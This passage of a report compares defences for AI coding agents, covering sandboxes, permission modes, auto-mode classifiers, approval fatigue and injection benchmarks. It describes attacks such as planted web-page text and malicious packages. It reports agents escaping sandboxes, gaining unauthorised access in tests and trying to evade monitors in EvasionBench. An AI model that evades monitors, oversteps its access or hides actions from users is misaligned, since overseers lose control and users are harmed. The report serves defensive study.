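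Outbound rules usually rely on a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each requested server against a list. The user has to allow the package registry because the build needs it, and the unwanted program can arrive through it. The proxy then stops that program from fetching more code from the attacker's server, or from opening a tunnel to an outside address as the agent in the ROME incident did. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Agenten-Sandbox*, stresses that a list of domains does not control content. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as GitHub can let data leave the sandbox.

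OpenAI partly avoids the conflict between downloading components and staying offline. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex works in two phases. The setup phase has network access and installs the components the user has specified. The agent then works offline unless the user enables internet access. Any secrets the user has stored for the job are available during setup, but Codex removes them before the agent starts. This protects them well from an agent that has read planted text. It does less against the unwanted program in this example, because a malicious component could run its script during setup, when the secrets and the network are available.

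Real credentials can also stay outside the sandbox for the whole job. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, the sandbox contains only a limited credential for a proxy. The proxy checks each request, for instance to make sure the agent is sending code only to the agreed branch, and then adds the real GitHub token. On a user's own computer, Claude Code can give commands a placeholder key and have its proxy substitute the real one in requests to approved servers, though this relies on an experimental setting.

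An arrangement like this could have prevented the theft at METR, because an agent can't hand over a key it has never had. An attacker could still ask the agent to use the key for them, and the unwanted program could send its own requests through the proxy while the session lasts. The proxy's checks are therefore as important as hiding the key. Short-lived credentials also help, because any leaked copy soon stops working.

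Quotas limit the computing resources the program can use. On a machine with 16 processor cores, a cryptocurrency miner left running after the build could use up to $16 \times 24 = 384$ core-hours a day. If the user limits the sandbox to four cores and sets everything in it to stop automatically after 30 minutes, the build and the miner together can use at most $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ core-hours. A processor quota does not limit the bill for cloud machines or model calls, so those need a separate spending cap.

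### What the main coding agents do by default

GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all had a built-in sandbox by October 2026, according to Cornelißen, but not every product switches it on. The table, based on the makers' documentation, compares Claude Code and Codex, as they run on a user's own computer, with OpenClaw, the agent that the altered Cline release installed.

| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenClaw |
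|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox by default | Off | On | Off |
| Where commands can write once it is on | The project folder, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | The project folder and temporary folders | A separate workspace, away from the user's files |
| Network access once it is on | None until someone or something approves a server | None | None |
| What stays outside | File and web tools, local MCP servers | Tools from MCP servers | The central process that runs the agent |

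Codex requires the least from its user. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex enforces file and network limits on macOS, Linux and Windows, and includes an example of putting an MCP server inside the sandbox. If the project folder is not under version control, which would let the user undo changes, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode. Its web search normally uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages. This reduces the agent's exposure to freshly planted text, but OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

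A user can easily undo much of this protection. If the user turns on network access for commands, those commands have unrestricted outbound access unless the user also turns on a separate feature that enforces a list of domains. Another setting removes both the sandbox and the approval requests. Zeng and colleagues tested Codex without either.

Codex users can also add restrictions. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a test feature that lets them stop commands from reading particular files in a project, such as those that hold passwords, while keeping the project writable.

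A Claude Code user who wants a strict sandbox has to change several settings. The first turns the sandbox on. If the sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, so the user also has to set Claude Code not to start in that case. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside a Linux environment that the user installs separately.

When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may try it again outside it. Depending on the permission setting, the user or a classifier reviews the second attempt, or it runs without review. The user can turn these retries off.

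The user should also restrict which files commands can read. By default, commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect. The unwanted program in the build could therefore read the user's cloud password even with the sandbox on, though it could send the password only to a permitted server.

Claude Code protects its own settings from sandboxed commands, because a program that could edit them could give itself more access. Codex's standard sandbox makes the Codex settings folder inside a project read-only for commands. Forever Security's tests show why this protection matters, because in them Codex changed settings that apply to the whole computer.

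An OpenClaw user has to turn the sandbox on and decide which sessions it covers. One option covers every session except the agent's main one. That protects the computer when strangers write to the agent in a group chat, but not when the agent reads a stranger's email in its main session. By default, the sandbox is a container with no network access, and it covers the agent's file tools as well as its commands. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* explains that if the standard container image is missing, the run fails instead of continuing without protection.

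Companies can set sandbox rules for their staff. OpenAI requires its employees to run Codex inside the sandbox, where it can connect to expected network destinations but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Anthropic lets administrators require developers to use Claude Code's sandbox and stop them from allowing extra domains.

### Fewer interruptions, some broken tools

Unlike most security measures, a sandbox can save people time. If a command can't reach anything important, the harness can run it without a permission prompt. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent, according to *Beyond permission prompts*. At that rate, a developer who used to see 50 prompts a day would see eight.

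That figure, which comes from one company's staff, measures convenience, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped or how much damage it prevented. It could also reflect better security if people read the remaining prompts more carefully, as Anthropic hopes, but the company did not report testing whether they do.

When Anthropic announced sandboxing, it said the feature ensures that even a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated". But its current guide calls sandboxing "not a complete isolation boundary", which is more accurate because several of the agent's tools run outside the built-in sandbox.

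Some ordinary tools also stop working. Docker, which developers use to run containers, is incompatible with Claude Code's sandbox, and most database software can't connect from inside it. The user can exempt a tool from the sandbox, but it then runs with the user's full access, so a project that needs many exemptions may have little protection. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that fixed limits alone may not balance security and usefulness, and suggests adding classifiers that look for attacks.

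### Misuse of what the task needs

A sandbox has to contain whatever the agent needs for its work, and an attacker can misuse anything in it. An agent that trains models, for example, needs a GPU. OpenClaw's containers can't use the computer's GPUs by default, but the user can add one or all of them. Adding only one limits the loss to that GPU. But if a stranger then asks the agent to train a model, the job runs within the sandbox's limits, and the operating system can't distinguish it from a job the user requested.

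A network rule that blocked the paid model service in the Moltbook case would also have stopped the agent's legitimate work. Limits on the programs an agent starts do not affect work done inside the model, as in LeechHijack.

For these cases, a deployer needs a check on who is asking, such as ResGate, along with quotas in case the check fails. Quotas work well for a ten-minute build but are less useful for a research group whose jobs run for days, because any quota large enough for the group's work also lets an intruder use a lot of resources.

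An attack can pass from one sandbox to another through anything that connects them, as it could through the shared cache at Cline. Locking down the files on the bug-sorting agent's machine would not have helped if the agent could still write to that cache.

### When the boundary is not where people think it is

A sandbox gives no protection when it is off, and an agent can get out through a gap the owner doesn't know about. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems in four incidents during security tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access.

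Ordinary users can make similar mistakes. Anthropic offers a separate program that runs all of Claude Code in a sandbox. If the user's settings file is missing, the program starts anyway with its own defaults, so Anthropic warns that a normal start doesn't prove the settings loaded. For the built-in sandbox, Anthropic suggests having Claude run a few test commands to see what the sandbox blocks.

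Using one sandbox for several agents would leave fewer settings to get wrong. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, presents three prototypes that do this for the agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Every command runs in a Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and servers the user allows. The user would not have to learn each product's exceptions, though someone still has to choose the folders and servers. Part of the aim is to make smaller, less capable models safer to use.

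The model's own behaviour matters most when a sandbox has a gap. According to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. That should make a gap less dangerous, but the results may not carry over to a real user's computer.

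## The case for leaving approval to the user

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent prepares to delete some from the team's shared server. The developer may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A sandbox can't determine which they meant, but the developer can quickly clarify if the agent asks.

The example comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which draws on the company's log of its agents' mistakes. It illustrates the main argument for leaving approval to the user, that only they know what they want. The user also chose the agent, connected it to their accounts and decided how much freedom to give it. Asking the user before each risky action respects those choices and allows for users who would decide differently.

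Anthropic's experience with automatic approval supports the point about knowledge. When the company examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through, the classifier had usually recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. It treated a loosely related remark, such as a request to clean up a proposed code change, as permission for something much more drastic. The user would have known what the remark covered.

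### From asking every time to asking a classifier

A permission mode determines what an agent may do without asking first. Anthropic documents six for Claude Code.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files in the project and running read-only commands | The user decides |
| Accept edits | The same, plus changes to files in the project | The user decides |
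| Plan | Research, with no changes to the code | The user approves or rejects a written plan |
| Auto | Reading files and changing files in the project, with a few exceptions | A classifier decides on most of them |
| Don't ask | What Manual mode allows, plus whatever the user approved in advance | The harness refuses |
| Bypass | Almost everything | The user's bans and a few fixed checks still apply |

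Users can also have Claude Code remember an approval and stop asking about that kind of command. Anthropic points out that the harness enforces these rules, so text that fools the model cannot change them. But people write the rules too broadly. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows nearly anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands, and that many of the rules were this broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

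Claude Code's auto mode is meant for people who would otherwise switch approval prompts off. The harness applies the user's own rules first, but ignores any that would let the agent run arbitrary programs. Most actions other than read-only ones and edits within the project then go to a classifier. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outsiders or opening a tunnel to the public internet. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

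The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. It also receives the project's CLAUDE.md file, so a planted instruction file might still influence it.

In the March tests, the classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. But it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic conceded that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

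The argument that the user chose the settings has also become weaker. Since mid-August 2026, auto mode has been the default on most of Anthropic's plans, and many people who use it will never have chosen it. However, a settings file inside a project can't select auto or bypass mode, so a stranger's code can't make that choice for the user.

### How closely people look

Users accept nearly every prompt. Anthropic put the rate at 93 per cent in March and 97 per cent in August. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most commands are harmless and an attentive person would approve them too. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. A plan in plain language is easier to compare with what one wanted than a line of shell code is. (People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring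 a different design.)

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

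Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Security engineers call this approval fatigue, or consent fatigue. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists it as a security threat to systems that use MCP and recommends rules that software enforces. But fatigue explains only part of the result, since testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Some probably didn't read the prompts, and others may not have understood them.

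The testers may have been less careful than developers protecting their own files, because a mistake in the test environment would do them no harm. Anthropic also published the results while making the case for auto mode. Still, carelessness about a test project would have to be very common to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people choose different modes for different work.

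### What users can't see

A user who stops reading prompts might still hope to notice an attack from the agent's final answer. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, tested whether the answer would reveal it. In August they published results from attacks on four models in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. They divided the successful attacks into overt ones, where the answer mentioned the planted action, and covert ones, where the agent did what the attacker wanted and then replied as if nothing unusual had happened. The attack success rate is the sum of the two:

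$$\text{attack success rate}=\text{covert rate}+\text{overt rate}$$

Existing attacks produced both kinds. An attack the researchers designed for concealment had a covert rate about 4 to 12 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier attack, depending on the model.

A language model judged whether each answer revealed the attack, and the researchers compared its judgments with human labels. They did not test whether users noticed the attacks. Some users would miss even an overt attack, so the overt rate is best treated as an upper limit on how often people could detect one from the answer alone. The study therefore gives good reason not to rely on the agent's own summary, and some reason to use approval prompts, because they show the tool call before it runs.

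However, an approval prompt shows only the call, so neither the user who approves an installation nor the model that proposed it sees the code that the package will run. TechRadar's *'Agentic coding tools have access to everything they need for this'* describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0din team in which every visible file in a project passed review because the harmful instruction arrived only at run time. Auto mode doesn't solve this either, because by default it lets an agent install any component that the project already lists, and a later release of that component can be malicious, as happened with Cline's command-line program.

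### The dispute over a web page summary

Anthropic supported its August decision to make auto mode the default with an outside test by Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 planted-text scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. The test shows little about what auto mode itself added, because only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded on average when the same models ran in bypass mode. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu, who had said the month before, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack".

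On 26 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a counterexample. When he asked Claude Code, using the Opus 5 model in auto mode, to summarise a web page, it ran an attacker's code on the user's machine in up to 80 per cent of attempts. Constantin (2026) reported this on 1 September in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*.

That percentage comes from very few runs. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version of the attack worked in three runs out of five, and that two set-ups of a second version worked in three and four out of five. Four successes in five are compatible with a true rate from about 28 to 99 per cent. Rehberger warned that the samples were small, but even a few successes show that auto mode could fail in this way.

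Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed and closed his report. It considers auto mode a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. It does not expect a classifier to catch a determined attacker who builds an attack from individually harmless steps. In its view, the real protection comes from operating-system isolation and control of network access.

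Rehberger replied that Anthropic was sending mixed messages by advertising a zero success rate for attacks and then declaring a working attack out of scope. He also reported that in a few runs Claude noticed the intrusion and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agreed with Rehberger that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker. Willison later accepted a reader's point that the attack was not classic prompt injection, because the model never followed planted instructions. He called it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's surroundings make an ordinary step dangerous.

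Anthropic is right about what a classifier can guarantee. But most people do not change a default setting or read how a company closes a security report, and they had heard that no attack succeeded. Crosley similarly calls Anthropic's answer honest but says the company should never have marketed zero successful attacks as a property of the product.

The episode doesn't show that manual approval would have been safer. Crosley thinks no reasonable reviewer would have objected to any single step. A user who had asked only for a summary might have wondered why the agent needed to run a program, a mismatch that users are well placed to notice. Judging by the experiment with testers, though, most users would have approved it.

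Anthropic tightened auto mode within days. A release on 1 September stopped it from automatically approving several kinds of action, including attempts to fetch a cloud machine's own credentials and to bypass network restrictions. The release also made the agent ask before first reading a file outside the project. Anthropic did not say in the release notes whether these changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack. In October it still announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the mode "does not guarantee safety".

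### Fewer prompts and better ones

A defender of user approval can reply that the evidence shows a problem with bad approval prompts, and that people would make better decisions if they saw fewer prompts. A sandbox can make many of them unnecessary. Edits inside a project can usually go ahead without one because version control lets the developer inspect and undo them later. Users can then focus on actions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing code or deleting shared data.

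Where the prompts appear also matters. Since June 2026, Claude Code has asked before changing certain files that can run code, even when the user has chosen to accept edits automatically (Anthropic, 2026). The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people judge better when they see the whole job. But approval of a plan can't cover instructions the agent encounters later, so the user still needs a prompt before the agent departs from the plan.

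The user must also be able to read what they are approving. In August, Anthropic (2026) fixed a weakness that let padding hide part of a command from the approval window. Since 30 October, according to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Code has not let users approve a previously blocked action that they can't read in full, even if only because their window is too short.

In auto mode, an approval in conversation has to be specific. To let Claude overwrite a branch's history, for example, the user must name the branch, and the permission normally covers one action. A user can also forbid something in conversation, such as publishing any changes. The classifier enforces the ban, but a written rule is safer because the ban can disappear if the harness condenses the conversation and drops the message.

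Logs help users catch attacks that approval prompts miss. If the agent can't alter the logs, they record the tool calls that a covert attack leaves out of the final answer. Auto mode has blocked tampering with session records since July. But someone has to read the log to notice the attack, and by then a payment may have gone through.

These changes are all sensible, but none of the published tests shows how many more dangerous commands they help people catch. The experiment with testers gives some reason for doubt, because most people still approved the planted command early in the session, though it was clearly dangerous. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. That is reasonable, because someone who expects a dangerous step and sees only a few prompts is in a better position than the testers were.

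### When nobody is there to ask

The case for prompts depends on someone being present to answer them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer whose unattended jobs compile daily notes from accounts on GitHub, Slack and Jira. A personal agent might similarly sort its owner's email overnight. If it has to wait for approval, the job stops until morning.

One solution is to refuse any action that would need a permission prompt. Claude Code's "don't ask" mode does this, and a setting added in November lets an agent continue with the rest of its job after a refusal. The user approves a list of actions in advance, and nothing else runs. This works for a job with predictable steps, such as collecting notes, but not for one that depends on what arrives in the inbox.

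The other solution is to let a classifier decide. Crosley notes that Meta's personal agent, Muse, also uses classifiers to judge whether actions are safe. But the limit on repeated blocks by the classifier is much less effective when no person is available to decide instead. When an unattended Claude Code session reaches the limit, the harness refuses the action but the agent keeps working, so it can try something else.

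Agents may look for ways round a monitor even when nobody has attacked them. Crosley cites EvasionBench, a benchmark from September with 50 tasks that each require a forbidden operation. Given three attempts, agents tried to evade the monitor in up to 98 per cent of cases and succeeded in up to 88 per cent. Ordinary work seldom requires a forbidden step, so these rates overstate how often evasion would happen there, but they suggest that an agent may keep trying after an action is refused.

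The user's most important decision about an unattended agent is therefore which accounts to connect. People can make that decision without noticing. In November Anthropic added a warning that appears when a new scheduled cloud task gets access to connected services the user did not ask for.

Connected accounts also make mistakes harder to undo. A developer can restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can reliably recall an email or a payment. The owner of a personal agent could let it draft replies overnight, then read and send them in the morning. This keeps the decision with the user but delays replies by a few hours. Someone with 50 drafts to approve may also soon stop reading them.

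## Where the views part and what the tests show

Few developers rely on a single defence. Anthropic, for example, trains its models to resist planted text, runs classifiers alongside them, offers a sandbox and still asks the user about some actions. People disagree mainly about which defence must work when the others fail. Tests can at least partly answer each of the four questions that divide them.

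### Is a low failure rate low enough?

Training, classifiers and human approval all let some attacks through, so relying on them means accepting some rate of failure. People who prefer isolation, authorisation or a sandbox object that an attacker whose first attempt fails can try again.

By the earlier formula, a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt grows to about 63 per cent over 100 independent attempts. At 0.1 per cent, reaching that level takes 1,000 attempts. A model that is ten times as resistant therefore makes a patient attacker try ten times as often for the same chance of success. The extra attempts matter if each one needs a new account, but much less if the attacker can send emails for free.

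Independence assumes that one attempt's result doesn't help predict the next. When that is wrong, the estimated risk from repeated attempts can be too high or too low. Suppose an attack always works in one situation out of 100 and never in the other 99. Its average success rate is 1 per cent, but repeating it against one agent in the same situation gives the same result every time. An attacker who learns from each failure, on the other hand, becomes more likely to succeed on later attempts.

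Both effects seem to appear in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which describes attacks on seven models across 1,024 tasks. Each attack began with a fixed text, which the attacker could then revise, up to 64 attempts in all. The third column below shows what independent attempts would have produced.

| Model | Success with the original text | Within 64 attempts, if independent | Within 64 attempts, measured |
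|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.2% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95.4% |

Attacks succeeded about four times as often against Sonnet 5 as against GPT-5.5 on the first attempt, but less than half as often when the attacker had up to 64 attempts. A single-attempt score can therefore rank models in the wrong order. Success rates were lower when the attacker had to change something in an application and not just the agent's answer, at 7.9 per cent for Sonnet 5 and 28.5 per cent for GPT-5.5.

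*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in filters. Its attacking model had six rounds to improve each text, with only that text's success rate as feedback. The attack success rate rose from zero to 28 per cent against an agent running GPT-4o-mini behind PIGuard, a classifier that screens tool results.

Fixed rules fail differently, because a gap in a rule either exists or does not. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested 33 variants of harmful tool calls against several sets of rules. Loosely written checks on the values in a call let through 18 variants, stricter checks let through 6, and permissions tied to the task let through 1. In simulation, the loose and strict checks performed equally well against an attacker who made one attempt without varying the call, but they failed 85 and 31 per cent of the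 time, respectively, against one who tried variants over up to 25 attempts. Persistence therefore helps attackers against rules too, but a gap stays closed once a developer finds and fixes it.

Detection changes the sum more than anything else. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the owner notices each failure with probability $d$ and then blocks the attacker for good. Every attempt ends in success, a block or another try, so even with unlimited tries the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

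$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,d}$$

If the owner notices one failure in ten, the attacker's chance of success is about 9 per cent when $p$ is 1 per cent, and about 1 per cent when $p$ is 0.1 per cent. A tenfold improvement in the model now cuts the attacker's chances almost tenfold. This is the best argument for training, but it holds only if the block lasts. An attacker who can open another account or move on to another victim can start again.

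The same arithmetic applies to people who approve actions. In one simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues assumed a reviewer who never tires and wrongly approves one dangerous request in ten. An agent fully controlled by an attacker kept making requests and got a severe action approved in 92.6 per cent of runs. A limit of three requests would reduce the chance to $1-0.9^3$, or 27 per cent. The assumed reviewer is far more careful than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, most of whom approved a dangerous command.

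Laboratories already publish attack success rates after 15 or 200 attempts. We could settle whether those rates are low enough if we knew how many attempts attackers make against agents in ordinary use and what share of the failures anyone notices.

### Can anyone know what a task needs before the agent starts?

CaMeL needs a plan in advance, Progent and ToolFence start with rules drafted from the user's request, and a sandbox needs a list of permitted servers. These defences all work best when it is clear from the request what the agent will have to do. Training and user approval depend on this much less, because the model or the user can judge each step as it comes.

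Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that AgentDojo makes planning look too easy. By their count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to plan as it goes. (Costa and colleagues' classification of the same tasks implies about 20, so the answer depends partly on where one draws the line.)

Their own benchmark has 60 user tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Pairing them with 28 attacker goals gives 560 tests. The average task takes 7.1 steps across about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and 1.4 applications in AgentDojo. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. For example, a bank refuses a payment above 500 dollars until the agent fetches a code from the user's inbox. The user's request never mentioned the inbox, so a plan based on that request would omit this step, and a filter that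 deletes every instruction would also delete the bank's.

These are the results for GPT-4o, except that Meta SecAlign is a specially trained version of Llama 3.3.

| Type of defence | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Changes to the prompt | Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
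| | Marking untrusted text | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Filters | ProtectAI | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| | PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| | PromptGuard2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Limits on plans or tools | Choosing tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| | CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| | DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

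Most of the agents with low attack success rates could hardly do anything. But DRIFT, which makes a plan and then has a model review departures from it, kept more than half of the agent's usefulness. Meta SecAlign has the best balance of security and usefulness, but the Llama model it is built on completed only 10 per cent of tasks. Training against injections is unlikely to explain why Meta SecAlign completed so many more, so something in the set-up may have held the plain Llama model back.

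The table is better evidence about usefulness than about security. Li and colleagues chose older models because newer ones have probably seen the standard attack in training. That attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 only 5.0 per cent of the time, and one written for the benchmark's own scenarios succeeded only 5.6 per cent of the time. The researchers also told agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which ruled out one of the main remedies for an incomplete plan.

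*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reports that CaMeL completed 25 per cent of a larger AgentDyn set of 141 tasks with one small model and 49 per cent with another, so its zero completion rate is not a fixed property of the design either. Undefended agents completed 65 and 79 per cent, so CaMeL still greatly reduced task completion.

Open-ended requests are also the easiest to attack. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left open. With no defence, the standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5 per cent of tests where the action was specified only in outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The rates for the two more closely specified kinds of task were 64 and 43 per cent. The defences Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11 per cent for all three kinds. But Progent and DRIFT often did so by allowing only read-only tools, which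 would also stop the agent from doing what was on the list.

Researchers wrote the tasks in both benchmarks, so neither shows how common such requests are. A company that runs agents could find out by sampling real sessions and counting how many needed a tool, recipient or server that nobody could have listed from the opening request.

### Does the action itself reveal misuse?

A tunnel to an unknown address looks suspicious no matter who asked for it, and classifiers, approval prompts and network rules rely heavily on signs like this. Supporters of authorisation reply that much misuse looks like the agent's ordinary work.

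Resource hijacking, in which attackers try to use up quotas and budgets, is the clearest case. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, these attacks succeeded 93.9 per cent of the time without a defence and 91.3 per cent with the guard system AgentDoG. ResGate, which also checks who is asking, reduced the rate to 19.3 per cent. AgentDoG made no difference to attacks on credentials and permissions.

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) shows the same difficulty in running a computer network. An agent reads a support ticket, an alert or a chat message and chooses one of six tools, the riskiest of which changes the network's configuration. That change is right only if the company's change-management system has approved it, and a claim of approval in the ticket is not enough. The researchers ran 80 attacks on each of three small models, or 240 runs in all. Half the attacks were blunt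 commands, and the other half were more plausible, such as a forged approval from a manager. Another ten scenarios, or 30 runs, involved changes with genuine approval.

| Defence | Attack runs ending in an unsafe action | Approved changes made, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 30 |
| Warning in the prompt | 25.6% | 30 |
| A second look by the same model | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Blocking all configuration changes | 5.0% | 0 |
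| Checking the approval record | 0.0% | 30 |

In the second look, the model received the task and the proposed call, but not the ticket or the approval record. It caught many unsafe calls but could not check whether anyone had approved them.

The zero in the last row follows almost directly from the design, because no attacker in the test could alter the record. Even at face value, 240 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.6 per cent. The result is good evidence that approval should come from a separate system, but we can infer little from it about companies whose records are late or wrong, or about agents that take several steps.

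An approval record also shows only who agreed to an action, not who benefits from it. Software cannot observe benefit directly, so it has to use identity, approvals and budgets as proxies.

A fairer test would run every defence with the same trusted record of who is asking, then again without it. It would also need requesters with limited rights, such as a customer entitled to ten GPU hours. If detection were only slightly worse without the record, the action alone would be enough for detection.

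### How much usefulness will people give up?

Blocking every configuration change cut unsafe actions to 5 per cent in the network tests, but a network engineer could not use such an agent. The block also did not prevent the remaining 12 failures, in which the agent disclosed the network's internal layout.

Other defences fail less completely. On AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model. DRIFT reduced the completion rate with Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2 to 45.6 per cent, while Progent and ROPE lowered completion rates by at most 7 percentage points.

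Whether such a loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a defence makes the agent fail an extra share $u$ of its tasks, each worth $v$. A share $a$ of tasks meets an attack, the defence lowers the attack success rate by $s$, and a successful attack costs $L$. The defence pays for itself when

$$a\,s\,L>u\,v$$

If a defence spoils 10 of every 100 tasks and each task is worth 5 dollars, it costs an average of 50 cents per task. If it also lowers the attack success rate by 20 percentage points and one task in 10,000 meets an attack, it saves money only when a successful attack costs more than 25,000 dollars. If one task in 100 meets an attack, that threshold falls to 250 dollars. A company whose agent pays invoices and a student whose agent tidies notes could therefore both be right to make different choices about using the defence.

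Deployers often cannot estimate $s$ either. In *Agents of Chaos*, a survey published in November, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents. They found 660 pairs in which a source linked a safeguard to an attack. Nobody had tested the safeguard against the attack in 382 of these pairs, or 57.9 per cent. Among the 278 tested pairs, the reviewers rated protection as strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139. These ratings involve judgement, and the survey counts what researchers write about, not what attackers do. But it shows that deployers often have to choose safeguards without a relevant test.

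The most direct approach would be to measure how many people still have a defence switched on after several months, and how often their agents encounter planted text. The early signs for intrusive defences are poor, since Claude Code's users often turned approval prompts off.

### Which controls complement each other

Truong-Le and colleagues found no safeguard that protected against every class of attack. The table below shows how the main defences apply to the three harms. Its entries are inferences from how each defence works, because neither AgentDojo nor AgentDyn includes a command line or a metered computing account.

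| Defence | Running an unwanted program | Resource hijacking | Denial of wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes a planted request less likely to work | Weak if the request looks ordinary | Uncertain, as the text may look relevant |
| Keeping untrusted text from decisions | Stops installs that are not in the plan | Weak if the stranger speaks as the user | Stops added calls, but not long results |
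| Authorising each use | Stops forbidden installs, but not a bad update to a permitted package | Strong if the harness knows who is asking | Strong if the rules limit the number of calls |
| Sandbox | Limits what the program can reach | Limits the amount, through quotas | Limits machine time, but not model calls |
| User approval | Weak, as the prompt does not show the package's code | Weak if the owner is not the one asking | Weak, as each call looks harmless |
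| Spending cap | No help | Limits the loss | Strong |

Controls complement each other when they fail for different reasons, as an authorisation check and a sandbox do. Training reduces the number of attacks that succeed, and monitoring the failed attacks gives defenders chances to block the attacker. A spending cap limits spending even if every judgement about the request was wrong, although it can also stop legitimate work.

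A second layer of defence adds little if the same attack defeats both. In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, adding prompt markings and an injection detector to task-bound permissions did nothing to stop an agent already under an attacker's control, and it reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed by about 4.5 per cent. Human review of actions taken after the agent had read untrusted text was more useful, lowering the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale, but the same review failed completely without the permissions.

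Recovery gets much less attention than prevention or detection. Of 452 safeguards in the survey, 247 are meant to prevent an attack and 141 to detect one. Only 14 repair the damage, for example by removing planted text from an agent's memory, and 2 help with the wider response. Cline made a mistake at this stage when it failed to revoke its exposed token.

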